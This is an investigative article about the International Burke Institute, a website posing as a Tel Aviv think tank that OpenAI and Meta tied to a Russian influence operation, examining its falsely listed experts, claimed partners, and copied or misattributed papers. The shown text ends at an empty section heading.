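# Experts falsely listed as affiliates of the International Burke Institute

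## What the International Burke Institute is and how it was exposed

The International Burke Institute (IBI) is a website that presents itself as an independent think tank in Tel Aviv. It publishes research papers, country reports and the Burke Sovereignty Index, a ranking that IBI claims measures how independent each country really is. It also lists hundreds of experts who supposedly work with the institute. Some had never heard of it, and others had died before it existed.

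In August 2026, OpenAI and Meta identified IBI as the centre of a covert influence operation run from Russia. OpenAI published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) on 25 August, after banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which covers Facebook and Instagram, followed later that month.

An influence operation is an attempt to sway opinion or politics by people who hide who they are or what they want. What they publish may still be true, and much of what IBI published was real scholarship that it had copied from elsewhere. Meta likewise removes such networks for their false identities and coordination, whatever their posts contain. If the two companies are right, IBI is also a front organisation, a body that appears independent but was created or is run to serve a hidden sponsor.

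### The first eighteen months

The domain ibi.institute was registered on 22 February 2025. Šlerka's *International Burke Institute* (2026), an investigation for the Czech outlet investigace.cz, found that in July 2025 the address still showed only a parking page, the placeholder for an unused domain. The institute became a registered nonprofit in Israel that same month, according to The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026). Articles that date the website to February 2025 are counting from the domain's registration.

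It is a little less clear when the site began publishing. For the Fortune report *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of dated copies of web pages, and found nothing published on the site before October 2025. But OpenAI reviewed a sample of 36 articles from the site dated from September 2025 to May 2026, so the earliest are dated a month before the first archived content. The articles may have been online for weeks before the archive saved a copy, or IBI may have backdated them, as any website owner can. Šlerka places the start of intensive activity at the end of the summer, which fits the first explanation somewhat better, but nothing published so far settles the question. Either way, IBI had been publishing for about a year at most when OpenAI exposed it, and by its own account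 more than 100 experts from 50 countries had already worked on its index.

On 24 May 2026, Blau (2026) reported for the Israeli outlet Shomrim that leaked Russian documents included a plan for a fake think tank in Haifa (*Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos*). This was a warning of sorts, but IBI itself was not exposed for another three months. On 17 July, the date for which OpenAI recorded the site's claims, the expert list still included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

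### How the trail led to Russia

OpenAI's investigators came across IBI while looking into AI-generated posts on social media. They found the ChatGPT accounts that had produced the posts, then followed links in the posts to IBI's website. OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia and gave several reasons.

The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, although most of the comments they requested were in English. They told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that the writer was Russian. They connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which conceal a user's location by routing the connection through another place. OpenAI does not allow access to its models from Russia, so a user there needs a VPN or something similar. One operator also repeatedly asked for summaries, in Russian, of the activity of a group of Telegram channels.

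Individually, these are weak evidence. People everywhere use VPNs, and Russian is a common language in Israel, where IBI claimed to be based. The instruction to hide the clues is stronger evidence because it shows an intention to deceive readers about who was writing. An Israeli institute with Russian-speaking staff would have good reason to want fluent English, but much less reason to want traces of Russian in particular removed. OpenAI published no account records with its report, so outsiders cannot check its judgement of "very likely" and have to take it partly on trust.

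Another clue came from an article on the website about Germany, which referred to "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called their government of social democrats, liberals and greens the *Ampelkoalition*, or traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours of red, yellow and green. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages. An English or German writer would be very unlikely to use the word, and OpenAI concluded that somebody had probably written the text in a Slavic language and put it through a machine translator, which left the word untranslated. The error is evidence of the text's original language, but not of the country its author was in. It is useful because it is independent of the ChatGPT accounts. The people promoting the site wrote in Russian, and at least one text on the site seems to have been first written in Russian or a related language. The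 Telegram channels contained similar errors. One of them, "American Observer", posed as an American outlet and promised its readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

Meta's investigation of activity on its own platforms also found links to actors in Russia. The two findings are not fully independent, since Meta started from information shared by OpenAI. Meta described the creation of a fabricated think tank as the operation's central tactic, which implies that the operators invented IBI. OpenAI was more cautious. It noted online traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented IBI in article submissions and at conferences, and said it could not determine how those people, the institute and the operators in Russia were related.

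Ynetnews' *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank* says the evidence establishes that a Russia-based campaign used and promoted the institute, but does not prove that Moscow created and controlled all of it. That was a fair reading of OpenAI's report alone. Meta went further and said the operators created IBI, but it did not publish how it reached that conclusion from its account data. Šlerka looked for a technical overlap with the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind the leaked plan, and found none.

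### What ChatGPT produced and what it did not

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to advertise IBI. They had it write posts promoting articles on IBI's site, and OpenAI found these posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some came from accounts with IBI's name and logo, and others from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users but did little except post IBI articles. The operators also used ChatGPT to write replies to real writers on Substack, which IBI's own account posted. The replies covered all sorts of topics and usually ended with a request to follow the IBI channel.

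Some of the work was only loosely connected to the institute. One operator generated German-language posts for a Telegram channel named "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), which routinely attacked Ukraine, the European Union and the German government and called for better relations with Russia. A second operator made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, including Lahme Ente. Some of these channels occasionally posted about IBI or shared its posts.

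OpenAI stated that its models had generated neither the articles on the institute's website nor the country reports built around the index. Of the 36 articles in its sample, 34 had come from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. Two later accounts get this wrong. The Insider wrote that OpenAI had found that ChatGPT produced the institute's published material, and Ynetnews reported that the operators used it to draft articles as well as comments. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, an early September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations analysis by the former US intelligence official Jessica Brandt, correctly reports that the operators asked ChatGPT for social media posts.

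OpenAI has an obvious interest in playing down its product's role, and only part of its statement can be easily checked. The originals of the copied articles exist, and copying needs no language model. For the country reports, there is only OpenAI's word. The statement also covers only OpenAI's models, so the people behind IBI may have used another developer's.

The operators did use AI on Instagram, where Meta found invented people, each with a name, picture and history, posing as analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees. AI had produced their profile photographs and videos of them speaking to the camera. Meta calls these "full-stack synthetic personas". Their photographs, videos and written biographies were consistent with one another, whereas a fake profile used to have a single picture that a suspicious reader could examine. Meta listed research articles among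 the AI-generated material that could support such a persona, and reported that the operators had placed fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic research platforms. It did not name the AI tools.

These invented people are separate from the expert list, which named real ones. The operation seems to have needed both. It needed personas to post whatever their operators wanted, and because personas have no reputation, it also needed the names of real professors, who would have refused to take part.

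### How many people it reached

The operation reached few people, as far as OpenAI and Meta could measure. OpenAI reported that typical posts drew few views and that IBI's official accounts had few subscribers, but it gave no exact figures. Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. About 200 accounts followed one or more of the Pages, and about 200 followed one or more of the Instagram accounts. The operators, who mainly targeted France, had spent around $6,400 on advertising, mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales.

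Even if the advertisements brought in all of those followers, each one cost about $16. Three other networks in the same Meta report spent far less per follower. Meta tied all three to people in Russia or to freelancers probably working for them.

| Network and its targets | Accounts following its Pages | Accounts following its Instagram accounts | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBI: Western audiences, mainly France | about 200 | about 200 | about $6,400 |
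| Fake local media: Hungary, before the election | about 15,200 | no accounts removed | about $1,400 |
| Local-branded Pages: France and several African states | about 184,200 | about 5,400 | about $21,400 |
| Fake news agencies and pollsters: Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | about 64,600 | no accounts removed | about $27,600 |

The gap is wide enough to conclude that IBI failed to build an audience on Facebook and Instagram, even though follower counts do not show how many people saw an advertisement or how many followers were real.

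The operation's Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each, according to OpenAI, and the German magazine Der Spiegel put the channel Lahme Ente at about 20,000, as Ynetnews relayed. These subscribers can't be counted as readers of the institute, because the channels covered German, French or American politics and only some of them mentioned IBI, and only sometimes.

OpenAI summed up the impact with the Breakout Scale, a yardstick that the researcher Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale sets aside the number of posts an operation produces and asks how far its material has travelled from the accounts that planted it. It has six categories:

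1. The material stays on one platform and within one community.
2. It spreads to several platforms or to several communities, but not both.
3. It appears on several platforms and reaches several communities on them.
4. It leaves social media, and mainstream news outlets repeat it.
5. Celebrities or other people with a large following of their own amplify it.
6. It brings about a policy response or some other concrete action, or carries a call for violence.

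OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three because it appeared on several platforms and there were some indications that authentic audiences had picked up its material. It was undoubtedly present on many platforms, but OpenAI chose the lower end because the evidence of pickup by authentic audiences was thin.

That rating dates from August and may be too low. In October, Šlerka reported that the index and several of the institute's studies had appeared in reputable media outlets and academic texts. Category Four more or less describes pick-up by reputable media. An operation with almost no followers can evidently still get its name into print, because one careless editor or author is enough, and follower counts don't measure this. OpenAI itself considered the operation's audience less significant than its infrastructure, an institute with apparent experts, papers and an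 index that the operators could have scaled up over time.

### The institute's defence

IBI responded on 26 August, the day after OpenAI's report, with an unsigned statement addressed to the French newspaper Le Monde, which had reported on OpenAI's findings. The Jerusalem Post quoted the statement at some length. In it, the institute "strongly rejects" its portrayal as a "real-fake Israeli think tank" and any implied link with foreign information operations. It says that it works in Israel, publishes original research, and keeps a freely accessible library of important present-day scholarship on sovereignty "with full source attribution". It also says it chose Israel deliberately because the country offers a natural setting for independent thought and for questioning the prevailing interpretations of world affairs.

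IBI also argues in the statement that third parties' use or citation of its publications, name or index "does not, in itself, constitute evidence of cooperation", or of coordination, funding or a common purpose (Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the passage in full). This is right as a general principle, since a genuine institute whose conclusions happened to please Moscow might well attract Russian promoters it had never asked for. The objection would stand if the ChatGPT accounts had only run fake supporters of IBI.

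Some of the posts that the operators generated appeared on accounts with IBI's name and logo, and OpenAI identified the Substack account that posted the generated replies as IBI's. These are hardly third parties. For its argument to hold, IBI would have to show that somebody else was running accounts in its name, and it doesn't claim this in the passages of its statement that the press quoted.

The library defence is even weaker. It could explain why the site carries other people's articles, and republishing with proper credit can be legitimate, but it cannot explain articles published under the names of people who did not write them, which is the opposite of full source attribution. The institute is right that it exists in Israeli law as a registered nonprofit, and "fake" is a loose word for it. But the serious charges are that it deceived readers about who was behind it and who worked with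 it, and its registration does not rebut either.

### A hijacked website and a new director

The site was still online when Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 27 August, and it stayed up through September and most of October. Several investigations were published on 22 October. VSquare's *Journalist Admits to Receiving Cash to Promote Fake Russian Think Tank* (2026) reported that the institute's founders in Israel had close ties to a man whom Estonia suspects of spying for Russia. IBI had claimed the United Nations, UNICEF, UNESCO, the World Bank and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute as partners, but all of them told The Insider that they had never worked with it.

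Within hours, somebody broke into the website and turned it into a catalogue of men's underwear. They renamed the International Burke Institute the "Ilya Boxer Institute" and its ranking "The Boxer Sovereignty Index, 2026 Edition", and gave every model the face of Ilya Gambashidze, the head of the Social Design Agency. A group that calls itself Rotten Reliable News claimed responsibility the next day. Its name parodies that of a Russian propaganda outlet whose web address the group now uses. Nobody has established who the group's members are or who pays them.

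*An Unsolicited Website Makeover* (2026) covers how the affair ended. It comes from CRC, a research group that had published its own investigation of IBI on 22 October. The hackers said the site was easy to break into because it let a new user become an administrator without any check. They also called it a "dirty vibe coded site", meaning that an AI model had written its code from loose instructions. If they are right, an AI tool did help to build IBI, in the limited sense of writing its web pages. But this is a taunt from people who had just hacked the site, and they did not say which tool was used.

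On 29 October IBI's newly appointed director, Roy Jankelowitz, published a statement that called the hack a crime under Israeli law and said that the institute had reported it to the authorities. The August statement had been unsigned. The hackers replied a day later with a parody that brought up the evidence of plagiarism and Israel's rules on foreign funding. By 2 November IBI had restored the website, was publishing new posts and had recovered its main Telegram channel. It was posting regularly on the channel again when CRC published its analysis on 16 November.

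## The people on the expert list

IBI's expert list, which has hundreds of names, is separate from the claim that 100 or more experts worked on the Burke Sovereignty Index. A person on the list was not necessarily one of the index's supposed contributors.

The claim about the index is harder to check. IBI scores nearly 200 countries in seven areas, from politics and the economy to "cognitive sovereignty", and says it combines statistics with expert assessment. Its methodology page lists the indicators and data sources, but Šlerka found no individual expert answers there and no detailed account of how IBI turns the data into scores. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the page which experts, if any, assessed which country.

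The site listed hundreds of people who supposedly contributed to the institute but, as Brandt noted in her analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, it still named no founder or leader in early September.

### What makes a listing false

A person is falsely listed if IBI named them as an affiliate without their agreement. The listing itself is easy to establish because the pages were public and investigators recorded what they saw. Showing that the person never agreed is much harder, since people do not keep records of agreements they never made.

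Dates are the best evidence. Someone who died before the institute existed cannot have joined it, and showing this requires no testimony. A denial from a named person is nearly as good, because that person knows whether they agreed, and IBI could refute a false denial by publishing a single email. A denial reported secondhand without the person's name is a little weaker, because other journalists cannot question the person further. Without a date or a denial, there is only inference from what IBI did to other people and what is publicly known about the person. Such an inference may be quite strong, but it should not be reported as a denial.

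IBI presented these people as its experts, and it needed their agreement to do so. Its page for the Czech law professor Radim Polčák, for example, is in a section of the website called "experts", which suggests to readers that he has something to do with the institute. IBI could answer that it keeps a library of scholarship, as it says it does, and that a library can list authors without their permission and keep listing them after they die. That defence would answer most of the complaints if the list had been an index of authors, which only shows readers who wrote a text.

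### The experts who denied any link

Susan Ariel Aaronson is a professor of international affairs at George Washington University. IBI listed her as an expert and posted a downloadable article that she had written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. When Quiroz-Gutierrez reached her by telephone in August, she told him that she was not associated with IBI in any way. She found the situation "really disturbing", especially because she works on AI governance, where she considers trust essential. She also complained about the lack of federal regulation.

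Aaronson did write that article, so IBI listed her falsely without misattributing the text. False listing and misattribution need to be kept apart, because a careful reader who confirmed that she wrote the article might well have taken this as confirmation that she worked with IBI. The library defence is also limited, because the affiliation IBI claimed with her would have been untrue even if it had credited every text on its site correctly.

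Quiroz-Gutierrez also mentions, without naming her, a listed author who did not know the site was using her name until Fortune contacted her. This is probably Aaronson again, since she is the only listed expert he quotes, so counting it as a further denial would be a mistake.

Polčák, vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno, learned of his supposed role only when investigace.cz asked him about it. According to Šlerka, he replied that the listing made no sense to him and that he had "nothing to do with them". IBI still had a page for him at the time, about six weeks after OpenAI exposed the operation.

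Masaryk University credits Polčák with 301 publications, mainly on law and information technology. IBI may have chosen him because of one from 2021, *Technological Sovereignty in European and International Context*, which anyone searching the web for academics who had written about sovereignty could have found. With so many publications, the match may also be a coincidence, and IBI did not always match people to their fields. It presented Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, as an expert on migration. Both cases would fit a list that somebody had put together quickly from public web pages, although nobody has shown how IBI compiled it. The university's page gives Polčák's office and telephone number, so IBI could easily have asked him.

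At least three more people on the list, all current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said they had never heard of IBI, according to Brandt, a senior fellow there. She does not name them, and neither does Šlerka, who repeated her finding in October, so other researchers cannot check what IBI claimed about them or whether it had attached any articles to their pages. Brandt's account is still close to first-hand, since they are her colleagues or former colleagues.

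These denials call for some caution because they all appeared after 25 August, when OpenAI tied IBI to a covert Russian operation. By then, anyone with a slight connection to the institute had a motive to play it down. A respected professor who had once answered a friendly email from IBI, for example, might choose not to mention it.

This is unlikely to explain the denials, however. Someone who wanted to play down a slight connection would probably admit it and call it unimportant, because an outright denial would be riskier if IBI still had the correspondence. Aaronson and Polčák denied any connection, and the people from the Council on Foreign Relations had not heard of IBI. The denials also came from three unconnected organisations in two countries. IBI did not need anyone's help to fill an expert's page. The articles that OpenAI sampled were all linked to listed experts, and IBI had copied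 nearly all of them.

### The experts who had died

Quiroz-Gutierrez found that the list included Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, both of whom had died before IBI was founded. Avineri was an Israeli political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who wrote on Hegel, Marx and the history of Zionism. In the 1970s he was director-general of Israel's foreign ministry. He died at the end of November 2023, at 90.

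Quiroz-Gutierrez gives no further details about Jiang Ping, which is a fairly common Chinese name. He almost certainly means the jurist who helped draft China's modern civil law and was president of the China University of Political Science and Law until he lost the post after the 1989 protests. The jurist died on 19 December 2023, aged 92.

Both men had therefore been dead for at least fourteen months when IBI's domain was registered, the earliest event that could count as its founding.

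Either man's heirs or publishers might have allowed IBI to reprint a text. That would make the reprint legitimate, but it would not make the author an expert working with an institute he had never heard of. An honest institute could also honour dead scholars on its website if it said they were dead, but Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the two men simply as experts among the site's other listings.

Avineri's inclusion is particularly careless for an institute that claimed to be in Tel Aviv. He was one of Israel's best-known political scientists and commented in its newspapers for decades. Anyone who worked in his field there, or who had tried to contact him, would very likely have known that he had died. His presence on the list suggests that whoever added him had neither worked in the field in Israel nor tried to reach him. The listing is false even if this inference about how IBI compiled the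 list is wrong.

### Fukuyama and Chomsky

Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were the two most famous people OpenAI saw on the list in July. Neither had responded to Quiroz-Gutierrez when Fortune published his report in August, and neither had officially commented by Šlerka's investigation in early October.

Their silence proves little, because well-known people receive far more requests for comment than they can answer, and websites often misuse their names. Not objecting to a listing does not mean agreeing to it. The case that IBI listed them falsely therefore rests on inference, and the grounds differ for each person.

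The case that Chomsky was falsely listed rests mainly on his health. In June 2024 his wife, Valeria Chomsky, told the Associated Press that he was in hospital in Brazil, recovering from a stroke a year earlier. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported that the stroke had affected the right side of his body and that he had difficulty speaking. The hospital in São Paulo discharged him later that month to continue his treatment at home. He had the stroke about twenty months before IBI's domain was registered, so he was already seriously ill, and in his mid-nineties, before the institute existed. It is very hard to believe that he became a contributor to an unknown website in these circumstances. His illness would also explain why he has not commented.

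Still, this is less conclusive than a date of death, because somebody who handled Chomsky's correspondence could have agreed to a request on his behalf, perhaps to reprint an old essay. His politics do not settle the matter either. He condemned the Russian invasion of Ukraine but also blamed the United States and NATO for provoking it, so an institute that criticised Western governments might have expected a friendly answer from him.

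Fukuyama is an active professor at Stanford University who publishes frequently, and nothing about his health would have prevented him from joining, but his politics make it improbable that he did so knowingly. He has prominently supported Ukraine since the 2022 invasion, and in March of that year he predicted that Russia was heading for outright defeat. The operation's posts attacked Ukraine and called for better relations with Moscow.

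But this argument has an obvious weakness, because IBI did not advertise any of this to the people it listed. Its index ranks the United States first, followed by China, Switzerland and Russia. Šlerka remarks that it does not look like propaganda at first glance. A busy scholar, even one with Fukuyama's views on Ukraine, could have accepted an invitation from an apparently serious Israeli institute without reading its country reports.

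IBI probably used Fukuyama's name without his agreement. It also listed two dead experts and at least five living ones who denied any link to it, and it routinely copied articles without asking. Neither OpenAI nor Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions a lecture, an interview or an original text that Fukuyama gave to the institute, although IBI would have had good reason to display one prominently. A statement from Fukuyama could settle the question, but until he makes one, it would be wrong to write that he has denied working with IBI.

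### UNICEF and the other supposed partners

IBI also listed organisations as partners, including UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, which denied being one. The site still named UNICEF as a partner in early September, when the Council on Foreign Relations published Brandt's analysis. Brandt pointed out that IBI's heated reply to Le Monde had not addressed the denial. In October, The Insider published denials from five supposed partners, including UNICEF.

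Aaronson knows what she has agreed to, but a press officer at UNICEF has to rely on records and colleagues, so an organisation's denial is slightly less certain than a person's. "Partner" is also a vague word, and a small institute might use it after one of its staff had attended a workshop at a country office. One organisation could overlook such a contact, but it is much less likely that all five did. A contact too minor for any of them to find would also hardly justify calling them partners.

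The UNICEF case is also the best evidence of how IBI behaved after it was caught. Somebody at the institute was evidently following the coverage in August, because Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the site changed the supposed author's name on the migration article within two days of OpenAI's publication. IBI was thus able and willing to correct an embarrassing page quickly, yet a week later it still claimed UNICEF as a partner. It could have excused the false listing of a professor as a clerical error that nobody in charge knew about, but by then the UNICEF claim can hardly have been an oversight.

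### Why the denials do not cover the whole list

The evidence so far concerns nine people. At least five denied a link, two were dead and two have said nothing. If "hundreds" means at least 200 people, these nine make up less than five per cent of the list. The evidence does not show that every name on the list is false.

If half of the listed people had agreed to work with IBI, the chance that five picked at random would all deny it is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 per cent. If only a fifth had agreed, the chance rises to 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. Five denials from a random sample would therefore be strong evidence against a list made up mostly of willing experts, but would be compatible with a list of 200 that included 40 willing experts.

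The five denials do not come from a random sample of the list. Investigace.cz, a Czech outlet, asked a Czech professor, and the Council on Foreign Relations reported on its own people. Three of the denials come from the Council, and if someone copied its staff page wholesale, those three count as little more than one observation. Journalists also have more reason to report a surprised professor than one who confirms the listing. The share of listed experts who are willing affiliates might be zero or considerable, and it cannot be estimated from these denials.

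Direct evidence also links some people to IBI, whether or not it put them on the list. In *Behind the Rhetoric of Sovereignty*, an opinion article in the American Jewish newspaper Jewish Exponent, the writer refers to "my work within the International Burke Institute". *Фальшивий аналітичний центр в Ізраїлі пов'язали з російською пропагандою*, ipress.ua's Ukrainian translation of VSquare's October investigation, reports that an expert who had spread the institute's material in Israeli media admitted to receiving cash, then tried to retract the admission.

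A real tie to IBI does not make someone a knowing participant in a Russian operation, since they may have worked with it in good faith, believing what it said about itself. IBI did not list such people falsely, since they had agreed, but it may well have deceived them about who they were working for. Ynetnews noted that OpenAI had not established that everyone associated with the institute was knowingly involved. The Insider found ties between IBI's leadership and Israeli activists, rabbis and members of parliament, but made a similar reservation about politicians and public figures who had attended events with the organisations it investigated.

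IBI listed hundreds of people, and for most of them nobody has publicly established whether they agreed. Given what is known about the others, a listing is very poor evidence that a scholar worked with IBI, and it would be unfair to hold it against anyone. But a scholar's good reputation is not evidence that the listing was false. The surest way to find out would be to write to everyone on the list and publish all the answers, including any that confirm the person agreed.

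| Person or body | What the site claimed | Evidence against the claim | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan Ariel Aaronson | Expert | Her own denial, on the record | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Radim Polčák | Expert | His own denial, on the record | Šlerka |
| At least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts, not named | Affiliates | Had never heard of IBI, according to their organisation | Council on Foreign Relations |
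| Shlomo Avineri | Expert | Dates: died in November 2023 | Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that he died before IBI's founding |
| Jiang Ping | Expert | Dates: died in December 2023, if he is the jurist | Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that he died before IBI's founding |
| Noam Chomsky | Expert | Inference from his stroke in 2023 and from IBI's other listings; no denial | OpenAI reported the listing |
| Francis Fukuyama | Expert | Inference from IBI's other listings and from his support for Ukraine; no denial | OpenAI reported the listing |
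| UNICEF | Partner | Its own denial, which IBI's August statement did not address | Council on Foreign Relations, The Insider |
| United Nations, UNESCO, World Bank, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | Partners | Their own denials | The Insider |

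## Real papers published under the wrong names

IBI published articles under the names of people on its expert list. It had copied nearly all the articles OpenAI checked. Some appeared under the real author's name, and others under the name of someone who had not written them. OpenAI described two of the misattributed articles in enough detail for anyone to trace the originals.

### A migration brief by a food scientist

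Kate Howell's page on IBI's website had her photograph and an article on migration governance, dated 21 January 2026. IBI presented her as an expert at the Migration Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. She is actually a professor of food science at the University of Melbourne. OpenAI found the same photograph on a speaker page from 2017.

The Migration Policy Institute had published the brief itself in April 2025. *Migration Governance in Unsettled Times* (Benton, Banulescu-Bogdan and Hooper, 2025) examines why governments find it so hard to plan immigration. Ageing economies increasingly depend on foreign workers, but public frustration over disorder at the borders pushes politicians into quick fixes. The institute's summary recommends open targets set several years ahead and gives the consultations in Australia and Canada as models. None of this is Russian propaganda, and the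 brief cannot have come from IBI, because Šlerka found that IBI's web address still showed only a parking page three months after the brief came out.

Somebody may have confused Kate Hooper and Kate Howell because their names are similar. This is conjecture, since IBI has not explained how it made the page. Kate is also a common name, and OpenAI may have picked a striking example from many.

The employer is better evidence of a mix-up than the names. IBI's page combined Howell's name and face with Hooper's workplace, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Somebody probably wrote "Howell" instead of "Hooper", then searched for a picture of Kate Howell and took one that looked suitable. A search for the right name would presumably have led to a picture of Hooper.

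A hurried or careless person could have done this, or a program could have, and the page doesn't show which. Language models sometimes replace a name with a similar one, and a script that collects portraits by name does not check each person's occupation.

OpenAI suggested another motive, that IBI wanted to look more legitimate by publishing authentic work while obscuring where it came from. The desire to look legitimate is convincing, but the Howell page does not fit well with an attempt to hide the source. Someone trying to do that probably would not have named the Migration Policy Institute, since a reader who looked for the article on the institute's website would have found it under its real authors.

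After OpenAI published its findings, IBI changed the byline to Kate Hooper, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Hooper did co-write the brief, which the Migration Policy Institute lists on its *Kate Hooper* page, but she is the last-named of three authors, and IBI left out the other two.

The correction weakly supports the idea of a mix-up, because IBI replaced Howell with Hooper, whose name is similar, rather than with Meghan Benton, who is listed first. But OpenAI had already printed all three names, and changing Howell to Hooper was the smallest possible edit. Hooper did not immediately respond to Quiroz-Gutierrez, so it is not known whether she had agreed to appear on the site.

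### A study of Pakistan credited to Nottingham

The other article is about the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, a programme of Chinese-backed power stations, roads and port works in Pakistan. Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at the University of Bradford and a research fellow at LUMS, a university in Lahore, wrote it for the journal *Critical Pakistan Studies*, where Cambridge University Press published it on 7 July 2025. IBI credited it on its website to a professor at the University of Nottingham who specialises in South Asian politics. OpenAI does not name this professor.

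Samad's *The China-Pakistan Economic Corridor* (2025) argues that the programme failed to deliver what its supporters promised. Samad writes that the army dominated the decisions, parliament and the provinces had little say, and officials chose projects for political reasons even when the projects made little economic sense. He based this partly on interviews in Islamabad and Lahore between 2018 and 2024 with people directly involved in the programme, and on fieldwork in the port of Gwadar. IBI therefore credited the Nottingham professor with years of Samad's research and with his criticism of Pakistan's army, which might well worry a specialist who needs visas and interviews in Pakistan.

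This professor worked in the article's field, so the byline was far more believable than Howell's. Samad discusses several other specialists on Pakistan in his opening pages, and a careless person or a program could have mistaken one of them for the author. Or IBI may already have listed the professor and needed a suitable article to fill the page. Both explanations are guesses, and OpenAI's report does not contain enough detail to choose between them.

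Samad's article came out under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone reproduce it in full for free if they properly cite the original. IBI could have legitimately republished the whole article by naming him and his journal, but it hid his name and so broke the licence's condition.

### How much IBI copied

OpenAI reviewed a sample of 36 articles linked to experts on IBI's website and published between September 2025 and May 2026. It found that 34 (94 per cent) were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

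OpenAI does not say how it chose the 36. If it drew them at random, the result can be used to estimate the share of copies among all the articles linked to experts in that period. The simplest formula for a 95 per cent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of copies in the sample and n is the number of articles in it. Here the formula gives 87 to 102 per cent, and the upper end is impossible. Statisticians have a better method for small samples and for shares close to 0 or 100 per cent, the Wilson interval, which gives roughly 82 to 98 per cent. Intervals calculated in this way contain the true share for about 95 of every 100 random samples. Even at the lower end, IBI would have copied more than four in five of these articles.

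If OpenAI's investigators chose articles that already looked suspicious, this calculation does not apply and the true share could be much lower. If IBI had 200 such articles and all 164 outside the sample were original, it would have copied 17 per cent of the 200, which is still a lot for an institute that says it publishes original research.

The sample did not cover the country reports, which OpenAI discusses separately. OpenAI does not say that the other two articles were original. Its investigators may not have found their sources, so 34 is a minimum for the sample.

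OpenAI wrote that some of the copied articles were years old and that others had the wrong authors, but it did not count either group. In his report for Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez did not distinguish copied articles from misattributed ones and wrote that 34 of the 36 were real academic articles misattributed to other people. Brandt's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations did not make the distinction either, although she wrote only that "much" of the academic work appeared to be copied and misattributed. The Jerusalem Post did distinguish between copied and misattributed articles.

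OpenAI presented the migration brief and Samad's article as examples from its review. If both belong to the sample, between 2 and 34 of the sampled articles (6 to 94 per cent) were misattributed. There is strong evidence that IBI copied on a large scale, but how often it also changed the author is unknown.

### What this does to the person named

IBI posted Susan Ariel Aaronson's article under her own name, although she has no connection to the institute. The attribution was correct, and her publication record remains accurate. The harm to her comes from being associated with the website's other content, which included a report that described France as "opened like a safe with historical capital". A reader could easily have assumed that Aaronson was happy to appear beside it.

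Misattribution harms both the real author and the person named. Readers who find Samad's research on IBI's site will credit it to the Nottingham professor, who risks looking like a plagiarist.

An editor who ran the professor's supposed article through plagiarism software would presumably find Samad's original. If the editor also believed IBI's byline, they would naturally conclude that the professor had stolen the paper, especially since Samad's version was published first. Howell runs the same risk, but an editor would probably suspect a mistake in his case, because a food scientist is unlikely to plagiarize a paper on migration. A false accusation of plagiarism is more believable the more closely IBI matched the name to the paper's subject.

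According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Meta found that the operators tried to place papers by invented authors on real academic platforms. Such papers would harm readers and the platforms, since an invented author has no career to damage. Aaronson could tell a journalist in one telephone call that she had nothing to do with IBI, but an invented scholar can't object. To expose one, somebody has to look for an employer, colleagues and earlier publications, and argue from their absence that the person does not exist.

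It would be worse still if IBI had published its own propaganda under a real scholar's name. The Nottingham professor might disagree with Samad's article, but it is at least serious research. A polemic would credit the professor with political opinions they may find repugnant, and there would be no original by someone else to prove that they had not written it. OpenAI thinks a speaker of a Slavic language drafted some of the site's articles, but it does not say whose names were on them. Whether any were credited to a listed expert is the most important open question about IBI's bylines.

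### The claim of full source attribution

In its August statement, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, IBI claimed that it publishes original research and credits every source in its library of works by sovereignty scholars. At most two of the 36 articles in OpenAI's sample could have been original, so any original research must be mostly elsewhere on the site, perhaps in the country reports.

IBI named the wrong author on both the migration brief and Samad's article. Its correction to the brief still left out Benton and Natalia Banulescu-Bogdan, although full attribution requires at least the names of all authors and the place of first publication. Howell's field is food chemistry, not sovereignty.

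In IBI's favour, genuine libraries also make mistakes, and IBI credited Aaronson correctly and changed the Howell byline within two days. OpenAI described only two wrong bylines in detail. Two errors among several hundred texts would be a respectable record, but OpenAI presented these as examples, which suggests that it had found more.

A cataloguing error would also explain only the wrong name, not why IBI gave Howell her own expert page with a photograph and a false employer. A single email to her would have exposed the mistake.

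The timing of the statement also counts against IBI. OpenAI published its screenshots of the Howell page on 25 August, and the next day IBI claimed that it credited its sources in full. By 27 August, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, IBI had replaced the incorrect byline. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions no such correction to Samad's article.

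## How the institute's name reached outside publications

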